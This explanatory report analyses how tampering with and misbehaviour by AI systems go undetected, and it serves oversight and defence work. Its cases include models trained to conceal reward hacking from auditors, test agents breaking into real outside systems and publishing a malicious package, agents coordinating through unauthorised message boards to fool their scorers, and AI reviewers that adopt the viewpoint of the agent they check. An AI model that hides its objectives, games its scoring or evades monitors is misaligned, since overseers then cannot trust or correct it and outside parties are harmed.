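A model can also lose variety during training and give nearly the same good answer again and again. Scores for individual answers stay high, but a program could detect the loss by measuring variety across answers the team already has. Bajaj cites a study of AI agents in which accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five test periods while the variety of outputs unintentionally fell by a factor of 6.5.

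Reward hacking is harder to classify. If a model has learned to get high ratings from an automated scorer with answers that are less useful to people, no analysis of the scorer's ratings can reveal this, but human ratings can. Whether the blindness is structural depends on whether human ratings count as an available signal, which the definition leaves open.

The paper's examples from everyday use are simpler. A New York lawyer filed a brief citing six court cases that ChatGPT had invented, and a search of a legal database would have exposed them. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer about a refund rule that didn't exist, and the airline could have checked the answer against its own policy.

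For someone who only watches ordinary traffic, a dormant backdoor is a better example of structural blindness than any of these. If the outputs are the same as a clean model's, no analysis of them can tell the two models apart. The same backdoor may be an incidental gap for a supplier who kept the training data, since someone could search that data for it. The category depends on both the failure and what the observer can see.

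Bajaj also reports that 19 of 36 publicly documented incidents (53%) were silent, meaning that no monitoring alert went off and people found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. This is weak evidence about how often monitoring fails. Even if the 36 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be from 37% to 68%. Five of the 19 were failures of the evaluation system itself, which the paper defines as silent. Without that category, the share is 14 of 31, or 45%.

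The sample isn't random either. Bajaj took the incidents from court records, regulators, academic papers, company reports and the press, so the sample overrepresents serious harm. Problems that a monitor catches within minutes rarely end up in court, which inflates the silent share. Undiscovered failures are also missing, and their absence lowers the share. The list also includes the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which was introduced in 1999 and has little to do with modern AI monitoring.

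Bajaj alone judged which incidents were silent. A second person, whose research the paper cites, labelled 20 of them, but only by type of failure. Because the list covers failures in general, it can't show what share of deliberate compromises would go unnoticed.

### Searching for hidden behaviour

Testers can go beyond a fixed set of questions by following up a model's odd answers and forming theories about what is wrong with it. Researchers have measured how well this works.

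In 2025, Anthropic ran the exercise described in the first section. Four teams investigated a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward model, the automated scorer used in training, and to conceal this. Three teams found the hidden objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Rao and colleagues report that the team without access to the training data failed.

If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be this team. The teams may also have differed in skill. *AuditBench* mentions another game from 2025 in which access to outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

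Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), a group that included some of the original researchers, rebuilt the model from Anthropic's game and compared ways of examining it in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They trained an open Llama model on documents describing 52 supposed flaws in reward models, then trained it to exploit these flaws and deny doing so. Two methods that used only the model's outputs almost never got it to mention reward models, although they had worked in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts on the original model.

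A tool that reads the model's internal activity did better. It revealed one feature that was active when the model exploited several different flaws, which suggests they had a common cause. The researchers aren't sure this would have helped an auditing team, because they didn't run a new game to test it.

The model told one user that July has 31.0 days and ended an explanation of photosynthesis by recommending documentaries. It did this because it had learned that reward models give higher scores to responses with decimal places and film recommendations, but it hid that reason. An attentive user could have noticed these oddities, but an ordinary benchmark wouldn't count them.

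*AuditBench* compares methods on a much larger scale, using 56 models. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or a habit of inventing citations, and has been trained not to admit it. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and succeeded if any was right.

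The agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58% by having a second AI model write many varied openings, which the tested model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. The next two best tools also needed only the model's outputs. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped somewhat with the easiest models, but were slightly worse on average than ordinary conversation with models trained more strongly in concealment. Access to a model's weights therefore does not guarantee success, at least with today's tools and this agent.

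One of the output-only tools, which makes a model write the user's side of a conversation, can help to find a trigger. Some of the models gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by talking to the models. When the agent used the tool, the models often produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, as in their training examples. With this clue, the agent identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 investigations of the two models with the weaker concealment training.

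These results are encouraging, but an operator looking for tampering would have a harder task. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behavior, and the agent took this as given, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often it would flag a clean model. Several of the best tools also require control over the raw text that goes into the model, which a customer with an ordinary chat interface doesn't have. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

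Audits succeed much less often when a model conceals its behaviour well. Sheshadri and colleagues found an average success rate across all the tools of 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations of the behaviour and had the stronger concealment training. Anthropic (2026) tested its own pre-release audit on three models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it. A person working with an automated agent identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, and an attacker would probably train a saboteur to hide its behaviour from an audit.

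## Review coverage: what people see and what they miss

The auditors in those exercises already suspected that a model had a hidden problem. In everyday operation nobody has that suspicion, so if a problem triggers no alarm, people discover it only by reading an affected output and realising that it is wrong. The fourth premise, that a person sees the alarm or the bad output, therefore depends on how much output people read and how well they read it.

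Review coverage is the share of outputs that a person or a monitor examines. Effective coverage is that share multiplied by the recognition rate, the chance that the examiner recognises a problem in an output that has one. A team that reads 10% of its outputs and recognises half of the problems in them has an effective coverage of 5%.

### The chance of at least one catch

If reviewers pick outputs at random, each affected output has a chance of being caught equal to the effective coverage. When tampering affects m outputs:

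chance of at least one catch = 1 − (1 − share read × recognition rate)ᵐ

Suppose a company's AI agent completes 100,000 runs a day, and someone has tampered with it so that 30 of them go wrong. Staff read 1% of the runs and recognise half of the bad ones they see. The chance that they catch at least one on a given day is 1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.5)³⁰, or about 14%. The first catch would take about a week on average. They would need 20 days to have a 95% chance of catching one, and by then 600 runs would have gone wrong.

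Reviewers would have to read about 19% of all runs to have a 95% chance of catching a bad run within a single day. At two minutes a run, that is more than 630 hours of reading a day, compared with 33 hours now. Training reviewers to recognise every bad run they read would be cheaper, but it would raise the daily chance to only 26%.

A single catch may not be enough either, because someone who sees one strange run may dismiss it as chance. The second catch would take about 13 days on average.

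The formula assumes that each reading is an independent chance to catch the tampering, which can be badly wrong over longer periods. One team with a 50% recognition rate might have a 50% chance of spotting any bad run it reads, whatever is wrong with it. Another might always spot some kinds of tampering and never spot others, with half of all cases in each group. Their chances of catching the tampering on the first day are similar, at 14% for the first team and 13% for the second. Over several months, though, the first team is almost certain to catch it, while the second never has more than a 50% chance.

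### What a clean sample rules out

If 1% of all outputs were bad, a random sample of 300 would still contain no bad ones about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So if reviewers read 300 random outputs and find nothing wrong, they can rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of outputs read.

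For the company with 100,000 runs a day, a rate of 1% would mean 1,000 bad runs daily. Its reviewers recognise only half of the problems they see, which doubles the limit to 2%. The tampering in the example affects 0.03% of runs, so ruling it out would take about 10,000 clean readings by perfect reviewers, or 20,000 by the company's reviewers.

### Choosing what to read

Reviewers can catch many more bad runs than they would by reading at random if they know where problems are likely to occur. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 daily runs involve passwords, payments or outside websites, and these include 24 of the 30 bad runs. The table compares three ways to allocate 1,000 readings a day, assuming the same 50% recognition rate.

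| What staff read | Daily chance of a catch if 24 of the 30 bad runs are risky ones | If none are |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random runs | 14% | 14% |
| 800 risky runs and 200 others | 87% | 3% |
| 1,000 risky runs | 92% | 0% |

Risk-weighted sampling, the mixed plan, lowers the chance of detection by only five percentage points compared with reading only risky runs, and it leaves some chance of catching an attacker who avoids the risky category. An insider who knows the plan would avoid that category, so the company should keep the selection rules from the people and agents under review. Reviewers also have to weight their findings when they estimate the overall rate of problems. Each bad run found among the 200 other runs sampled represents about 475 runs, while one from the risky group represents about six.

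Many teams read only the outputs that a monitor has flagged. This is efficient, but it can't reveal what the monitor missed. Reviewers read none of the unflagged outputs, so the formula gives a zero chance of catching a bad one among them, however many there are. This is why checking the flagged actions by hand would not have exposed the weakened monitor in the earlier example.

User reports cost the company little and can cover far more outputs than its staff could read. If one affected user in 200 complained, reports would give the same 14% daily chance as the company's own reviewers. But users complain only about harm they can see, and many agents work with no user watching. The company also has to separate useful reports from the usual grumbling, which Anthropic struggled to do at first with complaints about Claude Code. If tampering makes a product more pleasant to use, users may complain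 very little.

### Missing what is rare

People tend to miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), using an artificial version of airport baggage screening. Volunteers searching for tools among other objects missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did. People who almost always answer "no" tend to give up the search sooner and need more evidence to answer "yes".

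Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff objected in 2007 that many of these misses were hasty key presses. Volunteers missed few rare targets when they were allowed to correct their last answer. Hasty key presses can't be the whole explanation, because later experiments found the effect in harder searches even when people could correct themselves. The effect also occurs among professionals. In a 2013 study, 125 newly trained US airport screeners found more of the threats in simulated bags when half of the bags contained one than when 5% or fewer did.

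The most convincing evidence comes from a hospital's breast-screening service. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 that didn't into its normal work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

Bad runs in the company's example are much rarer than targets were in any of these studies. If their rarity cut the recognition rate from 50% to 25%, the daily chance of a catch would fall from 14% to about 7%. Seeding test cases would let the company measure the actual recognition rate, and might also raise it by making problems less rare. The airport screeners did better on rare targets after a short period of frequent targets with feedback. However, these studies all involved searching images. Reading an agent's log takes longer and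 relies more on reasoning, so the effect of rarity could be larger or smaller there.

People also rely too much on automated advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. A reviewer who sees a monitor's "safe" label beside each run faces much the same risk. The company can reduce it by hiding the label until the reviewer has recorded a judgement.

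### More code and fewer readers

AI tools give people more to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI within a year. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

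| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Median size | 35 lines | 61 lines |

The number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. On these figures, reviewers commented on about two-thirds more changes, but the number of changes that no human reviewed grew about ninefold.

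A reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so the fall in the share of reviews with written comments doesn't prove that reviewers became careless. But the typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled, which suggests a limit on how much close reading people can do. This could greatly help an attacker who needs to get only one bad change past review. If a reviewer who comments recognises sabotage half the time and one who approves silently does so 5% of the time (both rates are made up), the chance of catching the bad change would fall from 22% to 13%.

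The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This is reassuring about obvious bugs but much weaker evidence about sabotage, because engineers reverse a change only after they notice something wrong with it. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on the tools, so other companies may see smaller effects.

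*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often someone other than the author reviewed pull requests in open-source AI research projects on GitHub. Among pull requests with no trace of AI use, the review rate stayed at about 80% from early 2024 to mid-2026. The rate for those with traces of AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor. Pull requests from the people who submitted the most code were reviewed much less often, and their rate fell from about 50% to below 30%. How much code a person submits may therefore matter more than whether an AI wrote it, although the comparison would miss any AI use that left no trace.

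People can lose sight of an AI pipeline even earlier, when a prototype becomes a product. For *It Comes in Notebooks*, Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners who had put machine-learning models into use. Data scientists usually build a prototype in a notebook, a document that mixes code with its results, so they see tables and charts as they work. In production the code runs unattended, and engineers have to replace human attention with automated tests and alerts, which cover only the problems somebody anticipated. The interviewees also described privacy rules that limit monitoring, and failures that went unnoticed because responsibility was split between teams.

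### The sycophancy release

A person can recognise a problem and still fail to stop it. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version was sycophantic because of a fault, not an attack. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

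*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the checks OpenAI ran before the release. Automated evaluations generally looked good. So did an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers who talked to the model at length said it "felt" slightly off. None of the testers explicitly identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their suspicion, and it went ahead because the users in the A/B test liked the model.

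By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring and user feedback, the problem was clear to the company. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the old version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it relied partly on the same kind of data the update had been trained on. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes probably made the model more agreeable. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained on their ratings learns to flatter them, and it then scores better in a test that uses similar ratings. The expert testers judged the model in a different way, so their doubts deserved more weight than a simple count of good and bad results would suggest.

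The testers were right this time, but testers may often feel that something is off about a model that turns out to be fine, and OpenAI doesn't say how often that happens. Without that false-alarm rate, nobody can say how many harmless releases would be delayed if OpenAI stopped every time testers had doubts. A reasonable compromise would be to run another test when they do. In this case, testing both the old and the new version with questions designed to invite flattery might have settled the matter before the release. OpenAI has since said that it will let such concerns block a launch even when its measurements look good.

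### Two log reviews in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. The models were supposed to find hidden text on a simulated network. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public site for Python code, and 15 real systems installed and ran it.

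The earliest of these incidents happened in April, about three months before the review. Once Anthropic started looking, it found all three within a day, so almost all of the delay came from nobody looking. The company acknowledges that it and the partner that built the tests could have reviewed the logs more thoroughly. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed either. PyPI's automated security system removed the malicious package after about an hour, but the removal did not alert Anthropic to what its model had done.

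Only six of the 141,006 runs were bad, and each involved at least ten hours of the model's work. Reviewers reading runs at random would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance of finding one, even if they recognized every bad run they read. Anthropic instead used AI agents to search the logs, which made the review fast but missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR's planned independent investigation. They included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked real systems. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, the company disclosed this incident on 9 September, about eight months after it happened.

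Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude read those in the second. Anthropic reports that the search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. Finding all four is a useful check, but a search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search, and the first stage would have excluded any incident without the expected signs.

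A reviewer can also read the right log and misinterpret it. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In September, after more detailed experiments, Anthropic concluded that the models had been biased towards that belief despite strong evidence that the systems were real. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' own statements.

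METR had a different problem when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. There was far more relevant material than people could read. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other communicated by leaving messages in a shared store of software packages. About 700 of them went on to take part in the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the software that scored them.

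Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. Reading the messages and files alone, at one minute each, would have taken one person more than 1,100 hours. The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 in computing credits, and read a small number of extracts themselves.

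To find out how complete its material was, METR picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one back to the agent that wrote it. From this, METR estimates that it had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. A sample of 100 leaves a margin of about six percentage points either way, which is precise enough to show that METR wasn't missing half of the activity.

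The first investigator arrived on 29 July, three weeks after the agents set up the main message board, and METR published its findings on 26 August. For their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 agent records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They received a wider set in mid-August after pointing out this limitation. Until then, they had thought "PHASEONE" in the messages referred to a stage of a project, but it was the name of an agent that coordinated much of the work. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May.

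### AI reviewers

No company can hire enough people to read 100,000 agent runs a day, but an AI reviewer can read them all, and even a poor one could help a lot. Suppose it flags only 20% of bad runs and 0.1% of good ones. Each day it would flag about six of the 30 bad runs and 100 good ones, and staff could read all of these in less than four hours. If staff recognise half of the bad runs they read, their chance of catching at least one each day is 1 − (1 − 0.2 × 0.5)³⁰, or 96%, compared with 14% if they read 1% of all runs at random.

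This depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If the AI reviewer wrongly flagged 1% of good runs, staff would have to read about 1,000 flags a day to find the same six bad runs, and the research on rare targets suggests they would miss more of those runs.

It also assumes that the AI reviewer has some chance of recognising each bad run, but tampering usually produces many examples of the same problem, and a reviewer that can't recognise one may miss them all. As with the paired monitors described earlier, a second AI reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes.

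Tests on sabotaged research code suggest that current AI reviewers do much better than chance but are far from reliable. *ASMR-Bench* (2026) contains nine machine-learning projects and sabotaged versions that produce different results. Both AI models and people assisted by AI struggled to find the sabotage. The best auditor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and its first suggested fix was right 42% of the time.

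The two log reviews show that a reviewer can make the same errors as the system it reviews. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. One type, which reads the model's written reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

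METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the Hugging Face attack, although about 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made it look harmless. Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second Sol agent, asked to check the first, suggested that the summary might have overstated the concern, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

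Some errors were more ordinary. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of records. The investigators took some time to catch errors like these, partly because the agents had produced more than a thousand pages of analysis that was hard to check. They saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed a lie. METR thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes, but that people could not have done the work in the time available.

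AI review doesn't necessarily relieve human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed and interviewed software developers, nearly all of whom had some experience of AI code review. Its results did not support the idea that AI review eliminates the difficulty of keeping up with AI-written code. This may be because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI. One developer sometimes checked AI comments by looking at the lines of code they were attached to. That can show whether a comment is right, but not whether the AI overlooked something elsewhere. People and AI can also miss the same thing, as they did with the Claude Code bug that passed both human and automated review.

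Changing what an AI reviewer sees may reduce the errors it shares with the agent it reviews. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the same model individual results from the Mythos 5 incident, without the earlier reasoning, the copies were much more likely than the original to recognise that the systems were real. A company could therefore have one reviewer judge an agent's actions and their results without reading its explanations, and get a second opinion from another developer's model.

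The company can also keep having its staff read some runs that no AI has selected. If they read 200 random runs a day and recognise half of the bad ones, they have only a 3% chance each day of catching tampering that the AI reviewer always misses, but about a 59% chance over a month.

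## Telling an attack from a bug, drift or a planned change

The fifth premise is that a reviewer who catches a bad run, or an analyst who gets a genuine alert, still has to rule out innocent causes. These include faults, planned updates and drift (a change in inputs, or in the relation between inputs and right answers, that nobody intended as an attack).

### How much evidence it takes

Suppose 1 in 200 unexplained regressions is an attack, so the odds of an attack are 1 to 199. Bayes' rule gives the new odds once some evidence comes in:

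new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if it is an attack ÷ probability of the evidence if it isn't)

Statisticians call the part in brackets the likelihood ratio. In the marketplace example, an analyst might find that the fraud classifier has got worse only at spotting fake phone listings. If this is ten times as likely in an attack as otherwise, the odds rise to 10 to 199, a probability of about 5%. The supplier might then find that the account that uploaded the latest training labels had logged in from an unfamiliar place. If that is twenty times as likely in an attack, the odds rise to 200 to 199, or about 50%.

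The table shows the same calculation for 20,000 regressions. The assumed rates for damage to a single product are 50% of attacks and 5% of innocent cases, and those for an unfamiliar login are 40% of attacks and 2% of innocent cases.

| | Attacks | Innocent causes | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unexplained regressions | 100 | 19,900 | 0.5% |
| Only phone listings affected | 50 | 995 | 5% |
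| An unfamiliar login as well | 20 | 20 | 50% |

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent both among attacks and among innocent cases. An unfamiliar login probably meets that condition, since it has little to do with which products an innocent fault would affect.

Now suppose the second piece of evidence is that one phone dealer is suddenly selling far more fakes. Taken alone, this also occurs in 40% of attacks and 2% of innocent cases, which makes it twenty times as likely in an attack. But a classifier that fails on phones helps dishonest phone dealers whatever made it fail. If the surge happens only when phone listings are affected, both appear together in 40 attacks and 398 innocent cases, so the probability of an attack is about 9%. An analyst who multiplied the odds by twenty would get 50%, which is too high because the surge is only twice as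 likely in an attack once phone listings are known to be failing.

Downstream signals are often correlated. A lower test score, more failed tasks and more complaints may all follow from one change to the pipeline. Together they are good evidence that something changed, but they would look much the same whether the change was sabotage or a typo.

The starting figure of 1 in 200 is made up, and it matters as much as the evidence. If 1 in 20 regressions were attacks, the phone listings and the login together would raise the probability of an attack to 91%. If only 1 in 2,000 were, they would raise it to 9%. The right figure depends on the system, since fraudsters have an obvious reason to attack a fraud filter but few people would bother to sabotage a tool that summarises meetings.

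A 5% probability of an attack is far too low to accuse anyone, but it may justify saving logs before the system deletes them, since this takes little effort and the later steps depend on those logs.

### Narrowing down the cause

An engineer can start by replaying stored inputs through the current pipeline and comparing the results with the stored outputs. If they match, apart from the usual noise, the pipeline probably treats those inputs as it did before, and the failures may come from harder requests or a new kind of fraud. The engineer should also run the inputs that are failing now through an archived copy of the old pipeline. If the old copy fails on them too, drift is a better explanation than tampering. Replay can't rule out a backdoor if the inputs don't contain its trigger.

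If the pipeline did change, the team can roll back one change at a time. If the score recovers when engineers undo a change and falls again when they restore it, that change contributes to the problem. Undoing everything at once repairs the service faster but doesn't identify the cause. When many changes went out together, the team can undo half of them, check whether the score recovers, and repeat with the half that contains the cause. If only one of 16 changes is responsible, this takes four tests. Rolling back code won't remove the effects of poisoned data from a model that has already trained on it, so the team may have to restore the old weights as well.

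Many companies run the same model on several kinds of hardware or through several cloud providers. If answers get worse on only one platform, the weights and training data are probably sound, and the team can focus on that platform's serving software and who can edit it. If answers get worse on every platform, the cause is probably something the platforms share.

The team can also compare the date the problem began with the log of changes. A CUSUM chart gives an estimate of that date, since the rise probably began just after the running total was last at zero. In the ten-day example in the section on failure rates, that would be day 2. If nothing in a complete log matches, the team can rule out a planned update. A match is weak evidence of a planned update if the company ships changes every day, because any date will match something. An insider can also put sabotage into a planned release.

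Selective harm is suspicious, but faults can be selective too, as the idle-session bug in Claude Code was. Faults tend to follow technical boundaries, such as the type of processor, the length of a message or the format of a file. Attackers usually target a subject, such as a particular company, a political issue or a family of malware. Damage that follows a subject across every platform is therefore harder to explain as a fault, though a gap in the training data could cause it. Asking who gains is useful mainly when that person also had access, because somebody gains from almost any failure.

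None of these steps establishes intent, because rolling back a malicious edit restores the score just as well as rolling back a careless one. To determine intent, investigators have to inspect the data and code, find out who changed them, and look for signs of concealment. McAfee's researchers likewise needed the actual ransomware files.

Those records may not exist. Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026), an article by lawyers, warns that an attacker may have poisoned the data weeks or months before anyone notices odd behaviour, and that the resulting shift in outputs is hard to tell from normal drift. The customer's contract also may not require the supplier to help with an investigation.

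### Official advice on drift and poisoning

Gradual changes in a model's accuracy are more likely to come from drift, and sudden, large changes are more likely to come from an attack, according to AI data security guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies reason that attackers often want to change a model's performance quickly and by a lot.

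The rule covers only drift and attacks, but most bugs and planned updates also take effect abruptly. Some drift is abrupt too, such as the guidance's example of a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres. An attacker can also imitate drift by making changes gradually, as in the "boiling frog" attacks described earlier.

The guidance includes no figures for how often attacks are abrupt. If 80% of attacks and 40% of innocent regressions began abruptly, an abrupt start would double the odds of an attack, raising the probability from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 100. The rule is more useful once a team has ruled out faults and updates by other means, because the remaining innocent causes are then mostly gradual.

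The guidance's advice on record-keeping would probably help an investigator more. It recommends an unalterable log of data changes, in which each person cryptographically signs their own revisions. An investigator could use the log to see which labels changed, when, and under whose signature, but not why they changed or whether somebody had stolen the signing key.

### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

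In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic found these complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback and opened an investigation only in late August, when they had become more frequent and persistent. Its postmortem of 17 September describes three separate faults in the systems that serve its models.

The first bug began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing software mistakenly started sending about 0.8% of ordinary Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a coming feature that would let the model read very long inputs. Those requests got worse answers. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

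About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The routing was "sticky", so if a user's first request went to the wrong server, the next one probably would too. Some people therefore had a run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong.

By the dilution bound, a fault affecting 0.8% of requests can lower an average score by at most 0.8 points, which only a very large test would detect. The tests also have to go through the same routing as customers' requests, or they will miss the fault. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

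The second fault came from a configuration mistake made on 25 August on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to words or characters that didn't belong, so a user who asked a question in English might find Thai or Chinese characters in the answer. Some of the code they generated contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic rolled the change back on 2 September.

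The third bug was the hardest to diagnose. On the TPU servers, parts of the calculation that ranks possible next words used different numerical precision and sometimes ranked different words first, so the most likely word could disappear from the ranking. Engineers had worked around one form of this problem in December 2024. In late August 2025, they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround.

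The workaround had been hiding another bug, in a fast method for finding the most likely words. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together. The symptoms also depended on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, so replaying a failed request once might not have revealed the bug.

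Anthropic rolled back the third change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports that were consistent with the bug. Engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled the change back there too, as a precaution.

Customers received the explanation in pieces. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), its public incident log, listed two resolved faults on 9 September but left out the one that had produced the stray characters. Three days later the company added Opus 3 to its list of models affected by the token-selection bug. Some users had suspected a planned change. Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load, but customers had no direct way to check this.

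Several things slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to users' conversations, especially unreported ones, so engineers often lacked the inputs they needed to reproduce a bug. The three faults had different symptoms on different platforms, and together they looked like "random, inconsistent degradation". Staff did not immediately connect a jump in complaints on 29 August with that day's traffic change, because the change seemed ordinary. The first fault lasted 30 days before Anthropic began to deploy a fix.

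The faults were more likely accidents than an attack, though an attack could have produced the same complaints. The damage depended on the type of server and chip, not on the subject or customer. The models on Amazon's and Google's clouds were barely affected by the first fault and were not affected by the other two, so the weights were probably sound. Each fault came from a change made for an ordinary purpose. Engineers also reproduced the bug in the word-ranking method in a short program and sent it to the method's developers, who could run it themselves.

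An attacker with a specific goal would probably have left different evidence. The bad answers might have concerned one customer or one subject on every platform, and the edit that caused them might have been missing from the change log or falsely described there. A saboteur who only wanted to make Claude worse could have done exactly what the engineers did, since removing an old workaround that seems unnecessary is easy to pass off as a mistake. The postmortem attributes the problems to "infrastructure bugs alone" and describes no check for malice. Accidents are still a much more likely explanation, because a company that often changes such complicated software will introduce many bugs unintentionally.

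### Interference with training at ByteDance

In the summer of 2024, unexplained problems disrupted training runs in a research project at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. Cybersecurity Help's *ByteDance fires intern for allegedly sabotaging internal AI model* cites a report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian that the company's machine-learning team struggled to find the source. Large training runs often crash or stall because of hardware faults, so a few extra failures would not suggest sabotage.

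ByteDance eventually blamed a doctoral intern surnamed Tian. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports the company's claim that he tampered with the project in June and July because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources. The company dismissed him in August, one to three months after the interference began. The published accounts do not identify who first noticed the interference or which records led to him.

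Tian repeatedly denied involvement. *字節跳動提告前實習生「竄改代碼」！索賠3638萬元並公開道歉* (廖, 2024) quotes ByteDance staff as saying that he blamed another intern and complained to the police about false rumours. In November 2024 ByteDance sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore* reports that the company had already called rumours of losses in the millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated".

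The web page *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award* alleges that the edits altered random seeds, data loading and the direction in which training adjusts the weights. It says the edits were inside software containers that the team's version control did not track. The accusations are unverified, but the method is realistic. If engineers compared the onset of such a problem with their change log, they would not find the edits, because the log would not cover the containers.

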